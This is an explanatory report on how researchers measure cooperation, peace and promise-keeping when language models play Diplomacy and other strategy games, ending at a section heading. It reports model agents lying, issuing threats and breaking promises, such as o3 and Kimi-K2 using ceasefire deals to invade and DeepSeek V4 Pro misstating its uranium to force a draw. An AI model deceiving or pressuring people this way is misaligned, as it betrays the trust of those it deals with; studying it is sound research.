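# Measuring cooperation and peace in strategy games played by language models

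## What are these games, and what counts as peace in them?

The strategy games in this report are experiments in which a researcher gives each of several language models a nation or player to control, lets the models negotiate and act, and records whether they fight. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Here, an agent is a language model that has a role, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and chooses its own moves.

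Researchers run these games for different reasons. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) want to measure how well AI systems cooperate, because they expect such systems to act increasingly for people and organisations whose interests differ. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) uses the models as experimental subjects to test theories of why states go to war, but warns that the results do not carry over directly to real governments.

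The games fall into three families. In board games such as Diplomacy, agents move armies and fleets on a map and bargain between moves. In small repeated games, two or three agents each choose from a few actions every round, such as attacking or doing nothing. In crisis simulations, agents lead nations through a staged confrontation and choose from a set list of diplomatic and military actions.

Language models have played Diplomacy longer than the other two games. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with separate planning software, learned from records of human games and played at a human level. Mukobi and colleagues then got general-purpose models to play a variant of the game from written instructions, with no special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, did the same for the original game, with models small enough to run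 on a home computer. Newer board games also involve bargaining but have a different aim. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, give each player a secret objective and allow non-binding private deals, so an alliance lasts only while the players' objectives are compatible.

### How a language model plays a turn

A language model plays these games through a harness, the software and prompts that describe the game to the model and turn its text into moves. A separate program, the game engine, applies the rules and works out what happens.

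On each turn, the harness of Duffy and colleagues first converts the position to text. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighbouring provinces, the Austrian fleet in adjacent Trieste, the shortest path to each nearby enemy unit and the nearest places worth capturing. The harness then adds every power's orders from recent turns, the agent's current goals, its private diary, and a label for each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

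The models then negotiate by writing messages simultaneously, each addressed to one power or to everybody. The main benchmark has three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. After these rounds, each model writes a private summary of what the powers agreed, which moves it plans, and whether it plans to keep its promises. The summary matters because, according to the instructions, the model won't see the full negotiation log when it decides on its orders.

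Finally, the model receives a list of legal orders, writes out its reasoning, and submits one order for each unit. The engine collects the orders of all seven powers and resolves them together. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or writes something the engine cannot read, the harness prompts it again. If that also fails, the unit stays where it is. Such failures are common, with the engine rejecting between 6 and 14 percent of orders.

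Other harnesses divide the work differently. Mukobi and colleagues have the model write its reasoning, intended orders and messages in a single reply. Chupilkin asks for three short fields: an action, a message and a private explanation. Each agent then receives only its own past entries, unless the experiment allows communication.

The harness also sets the agent's goals. The standard prompt of Duffy and colleagues gives the goal as "world domination by controlling 18 supply centers" and advises the model to expand aggressively, so an agent that goes to war under this prompt is partly following instructions.

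### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan B. Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Drawing lots for the powers is the only element of chance. In the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), 34 provinces count as supply centers, and each center supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. Once those are taken, a power can grow only by taking centers from another power.

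The game moves in half-year turns, spring and fall. Before each turn, the players talk in private or in public. They may say whatever they like, and their promises aren't binding, even in writing. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all orders are revealed at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. After each fall turn, the players count their centers and add or remove units to match.

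Every unit has the same strength, and no province can hold two units. If two units try to enter the same province with equal strength, neither gets in. An army therefore cannot push out a defender alone. It needs the support of a second unit, which stays put and adds its strength to the first. In an example from the rulebook, a French army moves from Marseilles to Burgundy, where a German army stands, and a second French army in Gascony supports the move. The French attack with a strength of two against one, so the German army has to leave. But an attack on the supporting unit cancels its support, even if that attack fails. If an Italian army in Spain had attacked Gascony in the same turn, the German army would have kept Burgundy.

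A unit may also support the units of another power, which gives powers a reason to negotiate. With three or four units against neighbours who have as many, a power seldom gets far without outside help. It gets that help by making promises about later turns, and it learns whether the others kept their promises only when the orders are revealed. The rulebook also gives an example of this. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, but orders it to hold, so the German unit ordered into Prussia and those ordered to follow it all stay where they are.

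In Diplomacy, the first power to control 18 centers, more than half the total, wins alone. Under the older official rules, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the game could otherwise end only in a draw, which all surviving players had to accept and shared equally. The 2023 edition adds a turn limit and a time limit. If the game reaches either one, the player with the most centers wins. The versions for language models keep most of these rules. In *AI Diplomacy*, a public contest that the media company Every launched in June 2025, a model still won by controlling 18 centers, and each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

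### Zero-sum games, general-sum games and the prisoner's dilemma

Standard Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always matched by the others' loss. If a sole winner scores 1 point and the players in a draw divide 1 point equally, the scores always add up to 1, so no change of plan can make all seven players better off. Two powers can still gain by working together, but only if a third loses. Mukobi and colleagues conclude that players in standard Diplomacy cannot cooperate indefinitely, except when they are working towards a draw, and that a skilled player will spend much effort on deceiving and undermining others. They therefore wrote a variant in which players earn points for peace itself.

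In a general-sum game, all players can gain or lose together. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher, who devised the game, had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row in early 1950, according to the current *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who can each stay silent or confess. In the version below, the players are nations, and each cell gives A's score first and B's second.

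| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A scores 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A scores more by attacking, and the same is true for B because the table is symmetric. So both attack and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

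Mutual attack is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. When both players attack, each scores 1, and a player that switches to restraint drops to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its score from 3 to 5 by attacking. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it is not necessarily good for the players. Here it gives them the lowest combined score in the table, 2 points, compared with 6 for mutual restraint and 5 for a one-sided attack.

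The exact numbers are a convention. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry names the four payoffs temptation (5 here), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0), and only their order matters for a single round. Repeated play also requires that twice the reward (6) exceed the temptation and sucker payoffs combined (5), as New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Otherwise two players would do better by taking turns attacking each other than by keeping the peace.

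Chupilkin gives the agents only the ranking of the four outcomes, which is the same as in the table, because numbers might lead a model to calculate from one particular set of values. The agents then choose between "attack" and "do nothing" for up to ten rounds, and the first attack ends the game.

### Four things called peace

"Peace" has at least four meanings in this research. The simplest is that no attack has happened. Chupilkin counts a game as a war if any agent attacks at any point, and the war incidence is the share of games that are wars. Peace can also mean that the players have signed a treaty, which is an agreement about future moves that binds them only if the rules enforce it, or that a ceasefire has stopped fighting already under way. Finally, it can mean that no player has a good reason to attack. Mukobi and colleagues use "stable" in roughly this last sense, for an outcome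 that gives players no strong incentive to deviate from it.

A short invented game shows how these can differ. North and South play five rounds with the payoffs in the table, and both know the fifth is the last.

| Round | Agreement | North | South | Points (North, South) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Treaty of non-aggression | Attacks | Holds back | 5, 0 |
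| 3 | None in effect | Attacks | Attacks | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Ceasefire | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 5 | Ceasefire | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |

Round 1 has neither an attack nor a treaty, and round 2 has both. A ceasefire ends the war in round 4 and lasts until the end of the game. Nothing enforces the peace in round 5, however. It is the last round, so either side could have attacked and taken 5 points instead of 3 without retaliation. Neither did, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because neither noticed the chance. North finishes with 15 points, the same as it would have earned from five rounds of mutual restraint, and South finishes with 10.

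Now suppose one rule changes, so that nobody knows when the game will end. After each round, there is some probability *p* of another. Each side plans to hold back until the other attacks, and then to attack in every later round. An attacker gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Attacking therefore raises the attacker's expected total only if the expected number of further rounds is less than one. That number is *p*/(1 − *p*), which equals one when *p* is one half. If *p* is at least one half, neither side gains by attacking, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium even without a treaty.

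That still does not guarantee that the agents won't attack. Attacking in every round is also an equilibrium, since a player that holds back while the other keeps attacking only loses by it, and the agents may settle into that pattern instead. An agent may also attack by mistake. This calculation assumes that players can retaliate in later rounds, so it does not apply to Chupilkin's game, which ends at the first attack.

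The same mismatches occur in real games, including two that would score as successes if we only counted agreements. In the first, a Diplomacy game that Duffy and colleagues describe, OpenAI's model o3 played Russia and demanded Constantinople from Turkey in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, accepted, although it could have defended itself. On the next turn Russia took Constantinople and also moved on Ankara, and by the fall of 1905 Turkey had no supply centers left. In the second game, Kimi-K2 played France and offered Italy peace if Italy pulled back its armies. Italy complied in full, but France later invaded.

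The opposite error is to mistake poor play for peace. A unit stays in place if its order fails, and many of the smaller models also ordered more than half of their units to hold, possibly because their training data lacked Diplomacy strategy, according to Duffy and colleagues. If two such models don't fight along a shared border, the reason may be lack of skill more than a preference for peace.

Researchers who study real wars make some of the same distinctions. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) defines a ceasefire agreement as one that regulates how the warring parties behave but doesn't address the issue they are fighting over. It classes an agreement that does address that issue as a peace agreement, whatever its title. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård et al., 2022) reports 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020.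 That is about twenty per conflict, so most of them cannot have ended the fighting permanently.

From here on, durable peace means peace that meets two of these conditions at once: it lasts to the end of the game, and no player has a good reason to break it. Researchers can find attacks, treaties and ceasefires in the record of a finished game. It is harder to establish whether anyone had a good reason to attack, because that depends on what would have happened after an attack that nobody made. Mukobi and colleagues investigated this by putting one or two agents built to exploit the others into the game and measuring how much those agents gained.

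## How is cooperation counted from a game record?

The record of a finished game contains the players' moves, their messages and, in many harnesses, the models' private explanations. Researchers count cooperation from this record in four main ways. They check whether anyone attacked, count the rounds before the first attack, follow agreements from offer to fulfilment, and label the messages.

| Measure | What the researcher needs | What it leaves out |
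|---|---|---|
| War incidence | Whether anyone attacked in each game | When, how often and by whom |
| Peaceful rounds before the first attack | The round of the first attack, and the length of every game without one | Everything after the first attack |
| Agreements proposed, accepted and kept | Each offer and reply, the exact terms, and the later moves | Peace without any agreement |
| Labels on messages | The full text, and a person or model to judge it | What the sender did next |

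Some other scores have additional requirements. Nash welfare (the product of all players' scores) needs a game that awards points, exploitability needs extra games against players built to exploit the others, and escalation scores need a ranking of actions by severity.

### Whether and when the first attack comes

War incidence, the share of games with at least one attack, is useful only where some games stay peaceful. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) pits pairs of models against each other on a small grid, where each tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Of 54 matches, 46 ended with a nuclear launch and four with a conquest. War incidence was therefore about 93 percent or higher, so it can do little to distinguish the 15 models. In a game like this, researchers need a finer measure, such as attacks per turn.

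The time before the first attack adds information, but it is easy to average wrongly. Take four invented games of ten rounds each.

| Invented game | First attack | Peaceful rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Round 1 | 0 |
| B | Round 6 | 5 |
| C | Never | 10 |
| D | Never | 10 |

Two of the four games contain an attack, so war incidence is 50 percent. Those two games had 2.5 peaceful rounds on average. If C and D, the games without an attack, count as ten peaceful rounds each, the average over all four games is 6.25. This average is called the capped peaceful time because a game can't count for more rounds than it lasted.

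The average for A and B alone measures only how soon war came in the games that had one. If a new rule prevented the attack in game B, the agents would be more peaceful, but this average would fall from 2.5 to 0 because it would include only game A. The capped average would correctly rise from 6.25 to 7.5.

The same thing happens with real data. In Chupilkin's baseline, where two agents don't know how long the game will last, 52 of 80 games ended in war. War began in round 1 in 51 of them and in round 2 in the other, so these games averaged 0.02 peaceful rounds. When the agents knew that there were exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, after an average of 1.70 peaceful rounds. These averages cover only games with war, so they leave out the 28 baseline games that stayed peaceful for all ten rounds. With those included, the baseline average is 3.5 peaceful rounds, about twice the figure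 for games of known length. Chupilkin states this restriction and also reports how often war occurred, but a reader who quoted the averages alone would wrongly conclude that the agents who knew the length kept the peace longer.

In games C and D, "never" means only that nobody attacked within ten rounds. Statisticians call such observations censored. If all four games had lasted 20 rounds and C and D had stayed peaceful, the capped average would have been 11.25. Capped averages are therefore comparable only between games of the same length.

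A curve of the share of games still at peace after each round avoids much of this trouble. For the invented games it has two steps:

| After round | Games still at peace | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ■ ■ ■ ■ | 100% |
| 1 to 5 | ■ ■ ■ □ | 75% |
| 6 to 10 | ■ ■ □ □ | 50% |

The curve gives both earlier measures. Its final height is 100 percent minus war incidence, and the ten shares after rounds 1 to 10 (five of 0.75 and five of 0.5) add up to the capped average, 6.25. In Chupilkin's baseline, the curve drops to 36 percent after round 1 and 35 percent after round 2, then stays flat because every war began in those two rounds.

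Neither measure distinguishes one-sided attacks from mutual ones, so Chupilkin separately counts the attackers in each war. In the baseline, only one agent attacked in 25 wars and both attacked in 27.

### Agreements proposed, accepted and kept

Suppose, in another invented example, that agents propose 12 ceasefires, accept six and keep four. Three different rates follow from these numbers:

- The acceptance rate is 6 out of 12, or 50 percent.
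- The kept-agreement rate is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent.
- The share of proposals that led to a kept ceasefire is 4 out of 12, or 33 percent.

All three are correct, and "the success rate of ceasefires" could mean any of them. The kept-agreement rate is the usual measure of reliability, but it excludes offers that nobody accepted, so an agent that refuses eleven ceasefires, then accepts and keeps the twelfth, scores 100 percent.

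Acceptance rates depend heavily on the game. In Ricci's matches, the models accepted three of the 46 ceasefires they proposed and one of 14 peace offers. In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, the main group of model agents reached a deal in 94 percent of their negotiations. The higher rate doesn't mean these agents are more peaceful, because a negotiation in their game can run to eight messages, with several offers, and a player can break the deal afterwards. A ceasefire in Ricci's game gives the opponent three turns to finish a bomb without interference from tanks.

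The rate of kept agreements also depends on their terms. Ricci's ceasefire forbids ordinary attacks but allows a nuclear launch that uses six extra units of uranium, so a player could destroy the other player's base without breaking the ceasefire. And if the game engine blocks the forbidden attacks, every accepted agreement counts as kept, so the rate reflects the rules rather than the agents' behavior.

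Even an accepted peace may be weak evidence of goodwill. In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, the amount needed to build a bomb, and demanded a draw. According to Ricci, it actually had 24. GLM 5.2 had only 11 and accepted because a draw earned one point and a defeat earned none.

### Who decides whether an agreement was kept

If a player announces one action from a fixed list, checking whether it did what it announced is simple and requires no interpretation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) compares the public announcements of nine models with their actions and finds 20,428 cases in which a model broke its announcement. A judge, meaning a language model that labels text, is used only afterwards, to rate how openly the model's reasoning acknowledged the deviation.

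Promises made in free text are harder to count. "I will support you" may promise troops this turn, troops at some later point, or nothing definite. Researchers must choose a rule for interpreting such promises before they count them, and they often have a judge apply it. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reads each negotiation and lists what the players agreed, with instructions to record only explicit commitments of support, so "I have your back" doesn't count. If a promise doesn't specify a number of troops, the judge enters zero and marks the promise as unclear. Under the instructions, "this turn" means the current turn for the player who opened the talks and the next turn for the other player.

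Ordinary code then checks the later actions. The follow-through rate is the number of agreements a player fulfilled divided by the number it was supposed to fulfil. Another researcher can repeat this count, but it favours players who make vague promises, because those are harder to break.

When there are few agreements, the rule for what counts as a breach can change the result a good deal. Suppose that during one of the four kept ceasefires in the invented example, one side moved an army up to the border without attacking. Counting this as a breach lowers the kept-agreement rate from 67 percent to 50 percent.

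### Labels for negotiation tactics

A judge can also label every message in a game, whether or not it contains a promise. In the most detailed attempt for Diplomacy, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (December 2025), Li, Ng and colleagues used two collections of games between people. They tested their judge on a sample of the first, which has 11,366 messages from ten games. They used the second, which has 4,000 games from the website WebDiplomacy, to relate tactics to results. The site's administrator chose these games because they had several experienced players and no missed moves.

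The judge marks whether each message uses each of eight tactics, and one message can use several. The table gives each tactic's correlation with the number of supply centers a player gained or lost that year, followed by its regression coefficient controlling for message length.

| Tactic | Meaning | Correlation | Coefficient, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans and goals for a move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
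| Rapport | Building trust and understanding | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | News about other players' moves | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Explaining or guessing at moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliments | Praise for the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Encouragement about the recipient's position | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | The sender's opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

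To test the judge, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their agreement with each other was 0.678, so the human labels are somewhat uncertain too. They tried three small models as judges, with four kinds of prompt. Qwen3-8B agreed with them best when its prompt included both written instructions and examples. Averaged over the models, agreement with the researchers was moderate, and paid crowd workers did worse. Apologies and compliments were easy for the judges to label, but personal thoughts were hard.

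The choice of statistic matters here because several tactics are rare. Suppose two people label 100 messages. Both say yes to one message and no to 95, and each says yes to two that the other rejects. Fleiss' kappa, a more common statistic, gives 0.31, while AC1 gives 0.96. Li and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when people agree on nearly everything. Yet these two people agreed on only one of the five messages that either marked. The high scores for apologies and compliments, both of them rare, may partly reflect agreement that they were absent.

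All eight tactics were positively but weakly correlated with gains in territory. The strongest correlation, 0.24, corresponds to about 6 percent of the variation. Players who write more also use more of every tactic, so adjusting for length changes the results considerably. After the adjustment, rapport and concrete talk about moves are still positively linked to gains (the paper's text gives 0.51 for rapport, its table 0.405), but reassurance is negatively linked. Models based on these features correctly predicted whether a player would gain centers about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a simple baseline.

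For the final result, the researchers compared each winner with a randomly chosen loser who held the same number of centers. Winners negotiated more in the middle of the game. At five centers, for example, their yearly negotiation frequency was 20.0, compared with 12.5 for losers. At three centers there was no clear difference. None of this shows that the tactics caused the success, since a player with good prospects may attract more partners and have more to discuss.

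Li and colleagues then gave three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, the situation from 1,000 negotiations between people and had each write the next reply. Magistral, the largest, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it. All three differed from people in how they used reassurance and personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 human messages from phases in which players gained territory brought the models closer to the human mix. The researchers did not test the retrained models in full games, so it is unknown whether they would win more often or keep the peace for longer.

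### Why friendly messages are weak evidence of peace

In this study, success means taking supply centers, so the link between rapport and success is a link between friendly talk and expansion, often at a third player's expense. In one human game that Li and colleagues cite as successful persuasion, Turkey admits to having betrayed Russia earlier and offers a fair alliance. Russia then attacks Moscow with Turkish support and moves into Serbia. A count of friendly messages would correctly score this exchange as cooperation between Turkey and Russia, but it would not record the attack on whoever held Moscow and Serbia.

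Models show a similar gap between words and conduct. In the Diplomacy games of Duffy and colleagues, other powers usually rate a player as less friendly as its army grows, but OpenAI's o3 typically built a large army and still kept good relations. In a separate test, a model playing Turkey had to persuade six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small, to stop treating it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, so a relationship label may reflect successful deception.

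Friendly language can also occur alongside peace without causing it. In Chupilkin's games with messages, Anthropic's Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership more than any other model, and none of its games ended in war. But it also fought no wars in the baseline, where the agents could not read each other's messages.

A language model asked to look for deception directly can be an unreliable judge. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model to find deceptive messages in Diplomacy, and it flagged nearly half of all messages. They then had the model compare the moves proposed in a message with the orders that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy system, predicted for the sender without reading the conversation. This bases the label on what the sender is likely to do, but its accuracy depends on how good Cicero's predictions are.

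### How many games a comparison needs

Many of these experiments run about 20 games per model and condition, which leaves a wide margin of error. If 10 of 20 games end in war, the exact 95 percent interval for the true war rate is 27 to 73 percent. Sonnet's 20 baseline games were all peaceful, which is compatible with a true war rate of up to 17 percent. With a true war rate of *r*, the chance of 20 peaceful games is (1 − *r*)²⁰, which is still about 2.5 percent when *r* is 17 percent. Ricci applies the same method to GPT-5.5's seven wins in seven matches and gets an interval of 59 to 100 percent for its win rate.

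Telling two war rates apart takes even more games. A common approximation for the number needed per condition is 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates. That many games gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True war rates | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 17 |
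| 50% and 80% | about 36 |
| 50% and 70% | about 91 |
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |

So 20 games are enough to detect only very large differences, and the approximation is somewhat optimistic for samples that small. Chupilkin reports that adding a third agent raised the war rate for all four models. The increase was 5 percentage points for GPT-5, which is one game in 20, and two games for Gemini, so neither result means much alone. The combined estimate is an increase of 16.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 26. It is more reliable because it uses 80 games per condition and allows for differences between the models. Running more games would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to these four models and this wording of the prompt.

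## Can peace last in a game that only one player can win?

In standard Diplomacy, two powers can stay at peace for years, but nobody can win without taking supply centers from another player. Even a power that took all 12 unowned centers would have only 15, or 16 if it were Russia, and it needs 18. Lasting peace among all seven powers therefore means that every player gives up on winning. Whether that is sensible depends on what players get under the rules if they don't win.

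### Why every alliance has a target

Alliances are still useful, but once every supply center is owned, allies can gain centers only by taking them from other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy system, plays France and is fighting England. Cicero asks England to stop fighting so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The ceasefire would benefit both sides, but only because each could then attack someone else.

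Success also puts an alliance at risk. Suppose two allies conquer the whole board and divide it equally. Each has 17 centers, one short of a win, and the only centers left to take belong to its ally. Unless both prefer a draw, the alliance ends here at the latest. A cautious ally will attack earlier so that its partner can't attack first.

A draw lets the game end without a sole winner, but it protects peace only weakly. Under the older official rules, the surviving players share 1 point equally. If a power that breaks the peace either wins alone or gets nothing, attacking raises its expected score when its chance of winning is greater than its share of the draw. That chance must be above 50 percent with two players left, but 15 percent is enough with all seven, so peace is easier to break when more players share it.

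Players can also gain by eliminating someone before agreeing to a draw, because fewer survivors then share the points. In a four-way draw, each player gets 0.25 points. If three of them eliminate the fourth first, each of the three gets 0.33, so the scoring rewards them for breaking the general peace.

### Which versions allow a draw

In the game that Cicero played, the remaining players could agree to a draw. If the game reached a turn limit, the number of centers each player held decided the scores.

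The versions for general-purpose models leave less room for this. The published rules of Every's contest list only one ending, in which the first power to own 18 centers wins. Duffy and colleagues distinguish between elimination, survival to the final year, and a win, but the prompts they print contain no mention of a draw. The harness gives the model the year in which the game ends, and the prompt for choosing orders reads "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do," so an agent that settles for a stable truce with ten centers has failed by these instructions.

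Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a 2026 Diplomacy league for language models, has a turn limit. If no player has reached 18 centers by then, each player's score depends on its share of the centers. A peaceful survivor therefore scores something, but the game is still zero-sum at the limit because the shares add up to the whole board. An agent that gives an ally centers at the end loses as much as the ally gains.

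### How Cicero won with mostly honest messages

Cicero is the best-known evidence that a player can do well in this game without lying much. Between August and October 2022 it played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know one of the players was a machine. It scored 25.8 percent on average, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents.

Cicero's planning software chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. The language model then wrote a message that fitted those moves, so the message normally matched Cicero's plan at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues call the dialogue largely honest.

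This kind of honesty has limits. Cicero recalculated its plan each time it sent or received a message and played the latest plan at the end of the turn, so a promise could become false within minutes. It also discarded messages that would have hurt its own prospects, such as those that gave away a planned attack, so it might neither lie to a victim nor warn them. It modeled how conversations would affect the current turn, but not how they would affect relationships over the whole game. Its record shows that a player can be honest about its next move and still win, but it is not evidence of lasting peace.

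### A score with no points for peace

Duffy and colleagues (published August 2025; AAAI proceedings, March 2026) provide the most detailed measurements of general-purpose models in standard Diplomacy. The tested model always plays France, and copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, play the other six powers. Each tested model plays 20 games, which run until the game year 1925 unless someone wins earlier. Keeping the seat and opponents the same reduces variation between games, but the results apply only to France against fairly weak opponents.

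The score has three parts:

Game score = years survived + supply centers + (for a winner only) years remaining at the time of the win

The published averages make sense only if the years count from 1900, so a player that survives to 1925 gets 25 points. A winner gets these 25 points too, because nobody eliminated it. Here are four invented results for France:

| Result | Years | Centers | Bonus | Score |
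|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its last center in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Survives with its 3 original centers | 25 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Survives with 10 centers | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centers | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

The formula does not reward peace. A France with ten centers scores 35 whether it took most of them while they were unowned and then left its neighbours alone, or took five of them from an ally it had promised to protect. The points for survival give France a reason to avoid a war it might lose, but no reason to spare a weaker neighbour.

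OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest, 29.4, which is about what a survivor with four or five centers would get. That average alone doesn't show whether the model chose not to attack or tried and failed.

### Did friendships slow o3 down?

The harness also records how each model rates its relationship with every other power after each negotiation round. The ratings are enemy (−2), unfriendly (−1), neutral (0), friendly (+1) and ally (+2). Most relationships start as neutral and move towards the extremes during the game.

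As a power gains centers, it increasingly rates all the others as enemies, while their opinion of it stays closer to neutral. A power with 15 centers can win only by taking three more from the others, so it has a reason to see them as enemies. Claude Opus 4 was the only exception to this pattern. Ratings can be one-sided. In more than 40 percent of its relationships, GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated GPT-4o.

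Of the two models with the highest scores, other powers rated o3 much more favourably on this scale than Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relationships were slowing o3's progress, because a model may hesitate to take territory from its allies, so they reran the benchmark without messages.

| Condition | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
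| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. So o3 was clearly ahead in games without messages, and the two models were about level in games with messages.

This is weak evidence that friendships slow conquest, because the lead may not really have grown. The measured growth was 2.45 points, and the published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −3 to +8 points. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

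Even if the growth is real, it has other possible explanations. Without messages, Kimi-K2 may have played worse, rather than o3 better, and the published gap doesn't distinguish the two. Kimi-K2 sometimes succeeded by making threats, as in the game where it made Italy pull back its armies, and it couldn't threaten anyone without messages. Messages also make the prompt longer, and in a separate test with Devstral-Small, orders failed more often as the prompt grew.

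The ratings show how other powers rated o3, so they don't settle whether o3 tended to avoid attacking its friends. A more direct test would use o3's own ratings and moves to count how often it passed up weakly defended centers belonging to powers it rated as allies, and compare this with how often it passed up those of enemies.

An earlier experiment, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when models released in 2024 or earlier played Diplomacy with four agents, with and without negotiation. With negotiation, the final count for OpenAI's o1 fell from 17 centers to 10, while GPT-4o's rose from 15 to 17. Yao and colleagues concluded that intense social interaction can disrupt a good planner. However, o1's success rate with negotiation rose from 70 to 85 percent for moves and from 44 to 83 percent for attacks. If negotiation had merely confused o1, it should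 have made more mistakes, so restraint remains a possible explanation here too. The results have no margin of error, so they aren't enough to decide between confusion and restraint.

The messages in *SPIN-Bench* count somewhat against the friendship theory. In games with six agents, o1 labelled 1,991 messages, including its own, as leaning towards peace or conflict. GPT-4o sent 11 peaceful messages for every hostile one, while o1 sent about 7. Yet GPT-4o was the model that gained centers when negotiation was allowed. The comparison is loose because the labels and the center counts come from games with different numbers of agents.

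### Promises kept for one season

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models kept their promises while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o searched France's messages for promises and sorted them into four types. If it found several candidates, it kept only the one with the highest confidence. A second copy then compared the promise with France's next set of orders. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

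| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent. The kinds of promises they made explain little of this difference. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks much more often than the other models, and models tend to break those promises, but if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 percent.

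All four models kept promises to leave someone alone more often than promises to help. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand which promises would restrict their strategy most, and break those. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correct support order, which general-purpose models often get wrong. The second judge counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" may be errors.

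The measure is also weak evidence of whether peace lasts, because it covers only the next set of orders. Kimi-K2 made its demands of Italy in fall 1906 and invaded in spring 1908, three turns later. A promise of peace from 1906 could therefore count as kept despite the invasion. To check the judges, Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three settings of randomness, and the runs agreed on 84 percent of them. This shows that the judge is fairly consistent with itself, but not that people would agree with it.

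### Claude and o3 in Every's public games

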